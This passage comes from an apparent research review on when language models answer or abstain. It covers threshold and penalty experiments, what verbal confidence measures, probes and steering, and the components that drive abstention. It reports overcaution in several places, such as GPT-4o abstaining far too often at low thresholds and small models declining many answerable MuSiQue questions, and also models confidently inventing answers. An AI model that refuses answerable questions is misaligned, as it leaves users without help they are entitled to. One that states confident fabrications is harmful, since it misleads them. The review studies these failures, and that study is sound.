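In Phase 4, Kumaran and colleagues prompted the models to estimate privately the probability that their answer was correct. The models were to give the answer if this probability was above a stated threshold, and otherwise to output "5", which meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. The researchers varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. All the models except DeepSeek could output only a few tokens, so any comparison between confidence and threshold had to happen inside the network.

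All four models abstained more often as the threshold rose. For GPT-4o, the threshold and Phase 1 confidence had effects of nearly equal size, as one would expect if the model compared the two. However, none of the models followed the instruction exactly.

| Model | Points of threshold offset by one point of confidence | Policy temperature (points) | Indifference threshold at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
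| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 31 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 17 | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 39 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 29 | 67% |

A model that applied the rule perfectly would have 1 in the second column, 0 in the third and 80% in the last. GPT-4o was much too cautious. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the threshold was only 46%. Moon (2026, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*) points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, even a random guess is right 25% of the time, so it should never have abstained at that threshold.

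DeepSeek's indifference threshold was nearly right, but its abstention rate rose very gradually with the threshold. According to the fitted curve, at 80% confidence it abstains 34% of the time when the threshold is 50%, and still answers 35% of the time when the threshold is 100%.

The wording of the instruction mattered too. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced abstention rates above 80% at that threshold, so the chosen prompt was not unusual. Still, this selection method favours a strong response to the threshold, so Gemma's result is better evidence that it can follow such an instruction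 than that it normally does. The selection did not involve confidence, so it is less of a concern for the finding that Phase 1 confidence also predicted Gemma's choices.

The experiment supports the two-stage account that Kumaran and colleagues propose, but only as a functional description, which is how they intend it. A single set of components could produce the same curves if its output depended on both confidence and the instructions.

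### The threshold that a penalty implies

Outside an experiment, the right threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected score from giving it is:

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × λ = *p*(1 + λ) − λ

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns 0. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being correct then has a higher expected score from answering than from abstaining only when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and a model should always guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*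 that scoring models on accuracy alone rewards unwarranted guessing in this way.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule with an explicit threshold, τ. A correct answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one scores −τ and abstaining scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when *p* is above τ. At a τ of 0.85, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one scores −0.85. Neither version of the rule ensures that a model estimates *p* well or acts on its estimate.

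### Heavy penalties with little effect

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a test called RiskEval to examine whether models act on their stated confidence. They gave ten models the scoring rule above, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points, and asked them to state their confidence along with their answers. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and two that reason at length before answering.

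As the penalty rose, the models went on answering almost everything. Their stated confidence also barely changed, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. The clearest case is GPT-5-nano on GPQA Diamond, which should have answered only when it was at least 91% confident once the penalty reached 10. Its stated confidence averaged 68% and was fairly well calibrated, with an error of 0.09. Yet its choices agreed with this rule only 0.5% of the time, and it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

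Wang and colleagues then had software apply the threshold to each model's stated confidence. This raised the scores of all ten models on the two harder benchmarks, so the stated confidence contained information that the models had not used. But under heavy penalties the gain came mostly from not answering at all, and the improved scores were generally near or below zero. On GSM8K, GPT-5-nano was nearly always right but stated a confidence of only about 81%, so the software blocked many correct answers and slightly reduced its score.

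The models' confidence estimates were poor on Humanity's Last Exam. Qwen3-Next, one of the reasoning models, stated an average confidence of 94%, with a calibration error of about 0.8. At 94% confidence, answering is the right choice even with a penalty of 10. Poor confidence estimates therefore partly explain why the models failed to abstain on this benchmark. The results on GPQA Diamond are better evidence that models fail to act on their confidence.

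The prompt may also have encouraged the models to answer. It told them to provide their "best answer" and mentioned abstaining only as part of the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues added an instruction to use confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain, and it made almost no difference. But neither version of the prompt gave the confidence threshold, so the models had to work out that a penalty of 10 implies a threshold of 91%. The models in Phase 4 only had to compare their confidence with a number in the prompt.

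### Why an instruction can work in one experiment and fail in another

Moon found that supplying the threshold is often not enough, although the missing arithmetic is an obvious explanation for the difference. The main experiment used 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) and 500 factual questions. The prompt told a model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a stated figure. Abstention should have increased when that figure rose from 50% to 90%, but it fell by 5.5 percentage points.

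Changing the wording had a far larger effect. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", average abstention at a threshold of 75% rose from 20% to 91%. With this line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points. These models were already abstaining so often that their rates had little room to rise, but four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions in this format, and their rates still rose by at most 3.4 points.

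Moon also removed the need to estimate confidence by showing a model its own earlier answer and the probability that the answer was correct. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the small models averaged 0.04. The larger Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, but its abstention rate on ordinary questions still rose by only 3.4 points. Applying a threshold to a number in the prompt seems to be a different skill from applying one to an internal estimate.

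Size is probably part of the explanation, as the models in Phase 4 had 27 billion to 671 billion parameters. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% all of them scored worse than a model that always abstained. But RiskEval also included large models, so size can't be the only difference.

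The prompts also differ in how attractive they make abstaining. In Phase 4, abstaining was a numbered option that meant getting expert advice, while in RiskEval it earned nothing. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tested a prompt that offered 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Answering is then worthwhile only if the probability of being correct, *p*, is above 70%, since *p* − (1 − *p*) must be greater than 0.4. On a set of questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of them instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%.

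That prompt also asked for a confidence estimate and listed principles such as telling the truth, so the points were not the only influence. When Zong and colleagues varied the parts separately, the reward for abstaining had the strongest effect. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns a reward may matter more than how large the reward is. This would reconcile most of the results, since RiskEval varied only the penalty for errors, and Moon always rewarded abstaining and varied only the amount.

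If so, a prompt's wording mostly shifts a model's general willingness to abstain, and the numbers in the prompt matter much less. Such shifts can be extreme. When Zong and colleagues simply told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is comparing its confidence with any threshold.

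Software can make that comparison instead. Moon asked each model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct, converted the probability of "yes" into a calibrated estimate, and gave the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. The share of questions answered fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, this method scored clearly higher than letting the models decide for themselves. But it has to be calibrated on suitable questions. When Moon calibrated it on ordinary trivia and applied it to questions about obscure facts, it answered too often and did worse at a threshold of 75% than always abstaining.

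Training a model to apply the threshold itself proved harder. After Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose: 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when the prompt also contained the irrelevant instruction "Keep your reply to a few words", it went back to answering 93% of them, so the apparent threshold depended on the prompt's format.

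## What a model's stated confidence measures

When a chatbot states 95% confidence in an answer, most users assume the answer has a 95% chance of being correct. Researchers call this stated figure verbal confidence. For many commercial models it is the only measure of confidence available, because their developers don't release token probabilities. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) argues that verbal confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

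The answers a model tends to keep are usually the ones likely to be right. But when a model is disposed to keep a wrong answer, a stated confidence of 95% would predict its behaviour well while misleading the user about whether the answer is right.

### Rating an answer before learning of the choice

Kumaran, who also led the four-phase experiment, adapted a design from rodent studies in which an animal picks left or right according to a smell, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. In the adapted version, a language model first answered a question. In a separate call, it was given the question and its answer and rated how likely the answer was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The option to commit or abstain was introduced only in a third call, so the choice could not have influenced the rating. Committing meant showing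 the answer to a fictitious user, and abstaining meant replying "I don't know".

Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered without reasoning first. Their questions came from the four-option form of SimpleQA and from MMLU-Pro, a set of science and mathematics questions with ten options. Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B, this time with reasoning switched on, reasoned before answering. They also answered hard questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, and free-form questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

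Kumaran then compared how well confidence predicted two things about the same answers:

decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The AUROC for abstention measures how well confidence separates the answers a model withholds from those it commits to, and the AUROC for correctness measures how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.80 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness, a gap of +0.26 before rounding. Its log-probability confidence, computed from the probability of the chosen option, had an AUROC of about 0.62 for abstention and 0.66 for correctness, a gap of −0.04.

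The non-reasoning models also rated their answers from 0 to 100, which gives two verbal measures for each:

| Model | Benchmark | Gap, ten-step scale | Gap, 0 to 100 | Gap, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | SimpleQA | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Gemma 4 31B | SimpleQA | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | SimpleQA | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
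| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU-Pro | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | MMLU-Pro | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4o | MMLU-Pro | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3 235B | MMLU-Pro | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The median gap was +0.13 on the ten-step scale and +0.02 for log-probability. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, however, the two gaps are almost equal. Gemma 4's numerical ratings on MMLU-Pro are uninformative because nearly 99% of them were 100.

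In the reasoning models, the verbal gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median of +0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, at −0.08. Log-probability confidence was available for only seven of the combinations, and its median gap was slightly below zero.

The abstention prompt included the four-phase experiment's warning to be careful. Without it, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the gaps for the ten-step scale remained positive for every model on both benchmarks.

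### A threshold could produce the same gap

A positive gap doesn't prove that verbal confidence measures anything other than correctness. Suppose a model assigns confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 to its answers to four questions, the first and third answers are correct, and the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.6. Its confidence perfectly separates the answers it commits to from those it withholds, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. The AUROC for correctness is 0.75, because the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The gap is +0.25, even though each confidence could be purely an estimate of correctness.

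This happens because a threshold makes the decision depend entirely on confidence, whereas correctness also depends on facts that the model lacks. Even perfect calibration would not change this, because if 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct, confidence still can't distinguish them from the other 30%.

The small gaps for log-probability don't settle the matter either. If a model abstains by applying a threshold to the estimate it reports, any other measure of the evidence will predict abstention less well because the model isn't using that measure.

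### Subtracting what the two measures share

Kumaran recognises this objection and responds with a residual analysis, which has three steps:

1. For each model and benchmark, fit a straight line that predicts verbal confidence from log-probability confidence.
2. Subtract the line's prediction from each stated confidence. If the line predicts 0.80 and the model states 0.95, the remainder is +0.15.
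3. Measure how well the remainder predicts abstention and how well it predicts correctness.

Log-probability stands in here for the model's evidence about the truth. Kumaran reasons that if verbal confidence were only a noisy reading of that evidence, the part of it that log-probability doesn't explain would be noise, and would predict neither abstention nor correctness. If verbal confidence also had a separate commitment component, the unexplained part would predict abstention but not correctness.

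The non-reasoning models showed the second pattern. After its overlap with log-probability was removed, the ten-step confidence rating still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Log-probability, after its overlap with the rating was removed, still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

The size of the effect varied widely. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4's AUROC for abstention barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.77, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.71 to 0.54, leaving 17% of its advantage over guessing. GPT-4o's ratings from 0 to 100 retained 52% of their advantage over guessing.

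However, the prediction for the noise explanation holds only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. Suppose the evidence for each of two answers is 0.6, the threshold for committing is also 0.6, and noise changes the model's estimates to 0.7 and 0.5. The model commits to the first answer and abstains on the second. Subtracting the evidence leaves +0.1 and −0.1, which predict the decisions perfectly despite being pure noise. If noise affects the decision, then under both of Kumaran's explanations the model adds something unrelated to the truth to its evidence about the truth and compares the sum with a threshold. The analysis can't determine whether the added part is a readiness to commit or an error in the model's estimate of its own correctness.

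The analysis is evidence against the idea that verbal confidence is log-probability confidence with random error added when the model writes the number. It also suggests that verbal confidence contains little valid evidence about correctness that log-probability lacks. Kumaran allows that a subjective estimate of correctness can be inaccurate and still count as confidence.

### How good a stand-in log-probability is

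In the non-reasoning models, log-probability confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, so it measures the evidence imperfectly. But if it had missed much evidence that verbal confidence contained, the part of verbal confidence it doesn't explain should have predicted correctness, and in most cases that part did not. Log-probability confidence is therefore probably an adequate stand-in for the evidence in these models, and shared noise is the more serious problem.

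For Gemma 4, the remainder predicted correctness worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.41 and 0.40 on the two benchmarks. Kumaran takes such results as further evidence against a hidden truth signal, but they could also be a by-product of the subtraction. If both measures rise with something unrelated to correctness, such as topic familiarity, subtracting the fitted line can remove more truth-related variation than verbal confidence contained.

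In reasoning models, log-probability is a much weaker stand-in for confidence, because these models often give one option nearly all the probability by the time they answer. To get around this on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran cut off the reasoning at 95% of its length and asked for the current answer, but the leading option's average probability was already above 0.99. Verbal confidence predicted correctness better than log-probability did in four of the seven available combinations.

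In reasoning models, verbal confidence kept a median of 87% of its advantage over guessing when predicting abstention, after Kumaran controlled for log-probability and for whether the answer was correct. This isn't necessarily stronger than the result for non-reasoning models, because log-probability is a poor measure of the evidence here, and controlling for it leaves most of the evidence's effect in place. Controlling for correctness doesn't fix this, since a right-or-wrong label can't capture how strong the evidence for an answer was. Only the gap itself is well supported for reasoning models, and a threshold could explain it.

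### Where the stated number comes from

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might assess its answer as soon as it has given it and report that assessment later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly in Gemma 3 27B with trivia questions. Their prompt showed the question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then the request for a confidence rating. Attention heads can't use later tokens, so nothing computed at the line break can depend on that request.

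Steering at the line break raised or lowered the confidence rating, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating had its largest effect in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token immediately after the line break did not change the rating, although probes could decode confidence there too.

In a patching test, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the vectors for the answer's tokens with averages, which pushed confidence to the bottom of the scale. Restoring the original vector at the line break in a single layer recovered about 24% of the lost confidence. They also found that moving a line-break vector from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the confidence rating, and moving one in the other direction raised it. This is the best evidence that the line-break position carries confidence and not just the content of an answer.

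They then blocked attention between particular positions, using a shorter prompt:

- Stopping the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did.
- Stopping it from attending to the line break changed about 21%.
- Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers.

The information therefore seems to travel from the answer to the line break and then to the rating. All of these effects were partial, and Kumaran and colleagues describe this as the main route, not the only one. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, ablating the line break had no more effect than the control, apparently because the reasoning text held the same information.

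The process that generates the answer appears to have little direct influence on the confidence rating. Steering, patching and ablation at the last token before the answer had no effect on the rating. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained only 10% of the variation in the rating, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. These results fit a second-order account, in which the model evaluates the answer separately from generating it. However, the prompt began by telling the model that it would see an answer it had given before, which may itself encourage evaluation.

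### Reading the later decision from the post-answer state

Kumaran used 2,000 SimpleQA questions to look for the commit-or-abstain decision in Gemma 4 31B's activations at the token right after the answer, before any abstention prompt. A probe on layer 38 predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, while a probe for correctness levelled off at about 0.66. The model's three confidence measures combined reached about 0.82 for the decision and predicted correctness as well as the probe did. In Gemma 3, the probes reached 0.95 for the decision and 0.64 for correctness.

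Some difference between the two probes is unavoidable. The decision comes from the same network with greedy decoding, so the network's state and the prompt determine it completely, while correctness also depends on the world. Gemma 4's decisions also had little to do with correctness. It abstained on 14% of its correct answers and 17% of its wrong ones, so any signal that predicted those decisions well would have predicted correctness poorly.

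As a control, Kumaran trained probes at the end of the question, where the AUROC was 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness. Most of the decision signal therefore appears after that point. But the list of options and the answer both come after it, so the control doesn't show which of them produces the increase. In the four-phase experiment, activations just before the answer already predicted abstention better than the confidence measures did. A probe between the options and the answer would show how much of the signal depends on having answered.

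The two probes found nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.01 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). This is weaker evidence of separation than it may seem, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The result can also depend on the method. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared probes for accuracy and verbal confidence in Qwen2.5-7B and found a similarity below 0.04 in every layer. When they used differences between average activations instead, the similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply.

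Kumaran's steering test gives more direct evidence. It used two vectors from the post-answer position, one contrasting answers with high and low verbal confidence and the other contrasting answers with high and low log-probability. Kumaran removed the part of the verbal vector that lay along the log-probability vector, then added the rest at the last token of the abstention prompt. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained on only 15% of questions. The part specific to log-probability also changed the abstention rate.

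So a direction associated with verbal confidence, and distinct from log-probability, can influence the decision. The test doesn't show that the post-answer state normally does this, because Kumaran added the vector later, where the model was already choosing between the two options. Kumaran did not repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the two original vectors were hard to separate because their similarity was about 0.80. So the separation may be clearer in some models than in others.

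### Readiness to commit or belief in the answer

The same post-answer state also predicts whether a model will judge its answer correct. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether each was right. It labelled 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones as correct. Among the wrong answers, a probe at the line break predicted which ones the model would reject. The probe's AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best combination of outward measures.

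These judgements were about correctness and involved no choice about what to show a user. The result therefore suggests that the state could be a belief that the answer is right, often a mistaken one, which affects both the rating and the willingness to commit. The state also contains some information about the facts. Among wrong answers that the model later changed, the probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.61, while the outward measures did no better than guessing.

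Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found signs of a bias towards the model's own answer in two models with 3 billion parameters. They replaced confidently wrong answers with the correct ones and traced which components changed the confidence rating. A small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, raised confidence in the model's own answer, largely regardless of whether it was correct. But the researchers searched for these components using only cases where the correct answer lowered the model's confidence, which made them more likely to find such a bias.

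Verbal confidence can be a fair guide to correctness. On the trivia questions, it had an AUROC of 0.74 for Gemma 3, close to the 0.76 for log-probability. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a forecasting model's stated confidence and an internal probe both scored about 0.76. The stated confidence was still too high, since forecasts with a confidence of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time.

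Software can correct that sort of error if it has enough past answers to learn from. In the four-phase experiment, Kumaran and colleagues converted the models' verbal ratings into observed rates of success, which cut the calibration error from between 0.16 and 0.27 to 0.03 or less. But this cannot fix ratings that barely separate right answers from wrong ones, because the corrected ratings will all be close to the model's average accuracy. Ratings that hardly vary, like Gemma 4's string of 100s, have the same problem. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes checking for this before calibration, on the grounds that such ratings are not a valid measurement.

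### A signal that is separate but late

These experiments support a limited separation. The answer is already fixed when the model chooses whether to commit to it, and the signal that predicts this choice reflects more than the evidence used to select the answer. Researchers can read the signal before the model learns that it has this choice, and adding a related vector changes the model's behavior.

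The decision to abstain also depends on the prompt that follows the answer. Removing the warning from the abstention prompt halved GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA without changing any of its earlier answers or ratings. The post-answer state seems to determine which answers a model is more likely to keep, while the later prompt affects how many it withholds. This is close to the two-stage account, in which a model compares an estimate with a threshold. The estimate may be of correctness or of something less closely tied to it.

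A state that forms after a model writes an answer can't explain why a chatbot replies "I don't know" straight away, since the chatbot hasn't written an answer to evaluate. The state could affect whether a model withdraws, qualifies or acts on an answer it has already written. It might also affect a reasoning model's initial reply, if the model drafts an answer in its chain of thought and evaluates the draft before replying.

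## Network components that push towards answering or abstaining

When a chatbot immediately replies "I don't know", something in the model led to that reply before it wrote the first word. Some researchers looked for the cause in features, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to something recognisable, such as a familiar name. Others measured how much each attention head and MLP sublayer pushes the model towards answering or abstaining.

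### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for such features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and repeated the work in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction is a feature, which is active if it appears in the sum.

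The questions were about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

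Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-name feature made the model abstain on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and also on a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it abstain much less often. Adding the known-name feature reduced abstention only slightly, although in one example it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

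The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. Ferrando and colleagues infer that the later training linked abstention to a familiarity signal the model already had.

The unknown-name feature also affects content, because it weakens certain later heads' attention to the name. These heads normally carry facts about the name to the end of the prompt. Since the feature both interferes with retrieval and encourages abstention, steering it can't show that the choice to answer or abstain varies independently of the content.

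In 2025, work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested that the model abstains by default. Features that favour replies such as "I can't answer" tend to be active whenever a user asks it something, and features for familiar names and topics suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises and abstains when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

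Some invented answers could occur because the familiar-name features activate when they shouldn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, so the model may have recognised his name without being able to recall his papers. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model abstain.

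This evidence comes from a few prompts in one model, and not every intervention worked. Activating the unknown-name features didn't make the model abstain when asked about Michael Jordan. The successful interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

### Whether models normally rely on these features

The same concern applies to Gemma, because the steering vectors there were about twice as long as the residual stream vector itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the published Gemma 2 2B features at values that occur naturally. They copied a feature's value from a question about an unknown name into a matching question about a known one, and computed:

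installation strength = rise in abstention after copying / natural difference in abstention

Suppose a model abstains on 80% of questions about unknown names and 10% of questions about known ones. If copying the value raises the rate for known names to 17%, the installation strength is the 7-point rise divided by the 70-point gap, or 0.1.

The copied values reproduced only a small fraction of the natural difference. Abstention increased substantially only when Che and Li pushed the unknown-name feature beyond its natural range. The method can detect effects at natural values, since it found one for a different direction associated with refusing instructions. So the unknown-name feature can control abstention in Gemma, but the model doesn't seem to depend much on that feature alone.

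Che and Li also tried a cruder direction, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the "unknown" value had a strong effect but removing it had a weak one, as expected if other parts of the network hold the same information. In Gemma, removing it had the larger effect, which could mean that several components have to act together.

Many models also don't abstain by default. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested twelve models on questions about real and made-up Polish people and places. Probes could distinguish real names from made-up ones in all four model families, but only Gemma-4-12B abstained unprompted. Qwen3-14B confidently made up answers, and was right only 16% of the time even for the best-known tenth of the names.

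In Gemma-4-12B, steering along a familiarity direction could raise abstention on well-known names from 24% to 100%, or lower it on unknown names from 73% to 0%. A model can evidently detect that a name is unfamiliar without having learned to abstain because of it. Gemma's familiarity score barely predicted which questions about unfamiliar names the model would decline, whereas activations in late layers predicted this well.

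### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen and colleagues measure every component's influence on the commit-abstain margin, the gap between the highest logit for a token that starts an answer and the highest logit for a token that starts an abstention. They count 17 tokens as starting an abstention, including "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "I", and every other token in the vocabulary as starting an answer.

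Because the residual stream is a sum, the margin is one too:

margin = constant + contributions of all attention heads and MLP sublayers

A component's contribution is the inner product of its output with the difference between the two tokens' vectors. If a head's output is (2, 1) and the difference is (1, −3), the contribution is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −1, a small push towards abstaining.

Suppose a model receives a question that has no answer. Components in early layers add 6 to the margin, and components in late layers subtract 3. The margin is +3, so the model answers, and the first token of its answer is about 20 times as likely as the start of an abstention. If the late components had subtracted 7, the margin would have been −1 and the model would have abstained. Nguyen and colleagues argue that many invented answers occur because the late components respond to the missing information too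 weakly to outweigh the push towards answering.

They measured the margin in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. But the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

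The averages for the ten models differ greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Why some questions are unanswerable | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Nobody knows the answer | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage doesn't contain the answer | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | A necessary document is missing | 10% | 42% |

Overall, the models declined 29% of the answerable questions, slightly more than the share of unanswerable ones they answered. So they had no general bias towards answering, and on MuSiQue they were far too cautious. (How often current leading models guess is a separate matter, on which models this small are a poor guide.)

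### Opening and closing gates

To find the components behind the margin, Nguyen and colleagues adapted a method that Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Causal Head Gating*. They first chose 72 to 87 candidates per model whose contributions differed most between answerable and unanswerable questions. Each candidate got a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. An optimiser then adjusted the gates while the model's weights stayed fixed:

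1. It searched for gates that raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. From that starting point, it continued with added pressure to open every gate.
3. From the same starting point, it ran again with added pressure to close every gate.

Nguyen and colleagues call a component "commitment-promoting", or a C-component, if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close it, and "abstention-promoting", or an A-component, if its gate stays closed despite the pressure to open it. Components whose gates follow the pressure count as irrelevant. The researchers repeated the procedure from ten random starting points and kept the components that had the same role in at least eight.

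Nguyen and colleagues call these components the commit-abstain circuit. The circuit contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components, ranging from 2.0% in Gemma 3 12B (16 components) to 11.8% in Gemma 3 4B (36 components). About a quarter of the circuit's components were MLP sublayers. The initial choice of candidates limits how large the circuit can be, but this probably isn't why it is small. When they quadrupled the number of candidates in three models, the circuit grew by at most three components.

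The names of the two types can be misleading, because whether the optimiser opens a gate depends on where the component's contribution is higher, not on whether the component favours answering overall. The last row of this table is an example from Nguyen and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented.

| Effect of the component | Answerable | Unanswerable | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
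| Favours answering when it finds a fact | +4 | +1 | +3 | C-component |
| Favours abstaining when information is missing | 0 | −3 | +3 | C-component |
| Favours answering equally on every question | +6 | +6 | 0 | Irrelevant |
| Favours answering, most of all on unanswerable questions | +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | A-component |

A component that only pushes towards abstaining can therefore count as commitment-promoting. The optimiser adjusts all the gates together, so the labels may not always follow this rule. Still, it is safer to think of C-components as those that help distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, and of A-components as those that hinder this. Nam and colleagues' terms for the two roles, "facilitating" and "interfering", fit better.

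### The order of the layers

Nguyen and colleagues describe a push towards answering that builds up in earlier layers and a correction that comes later. One piece of evidence is that C-components tend to come first. In the first 60% of the network, they outnumbered A-components by 2.7 to 1 on average in the eight models that had any A-components there. Over whole networks, the two types were about equally common. But a C-component may favour abstaining, so this ordering is only weak evidence of when the push towards answering occurs.

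The running total of the margin is better evidence, because it uses the actual sign of each contribution. On unanswerable questions, the total rose until about 80% of the way through the layers, whether the model went on to answer or abstain. It then fell sharply if the model abstained, but if the model answered, it kept rising until about 90% before it began to fall.

The models may still have made the choice earlier. The margin measures only a component's direct contribution to the final logits, and an early component can act mostly through later ones. When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B towards answering or abstaining, their vector was most effective around the middle of the network.

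### Why removing C-components led to more answers

Nguyen and colleagues then ablated the circuit's components and tested each model on 1,500 held-out questions. Ablating the C-components changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although the name "commitment-promoting" suggests that models should answer less without them. The effect varied widely between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, 60% of decisions switched to answering, while Gemma 3 4B moved slightly towards abstaining and Gemma 3 12B hardly changed.

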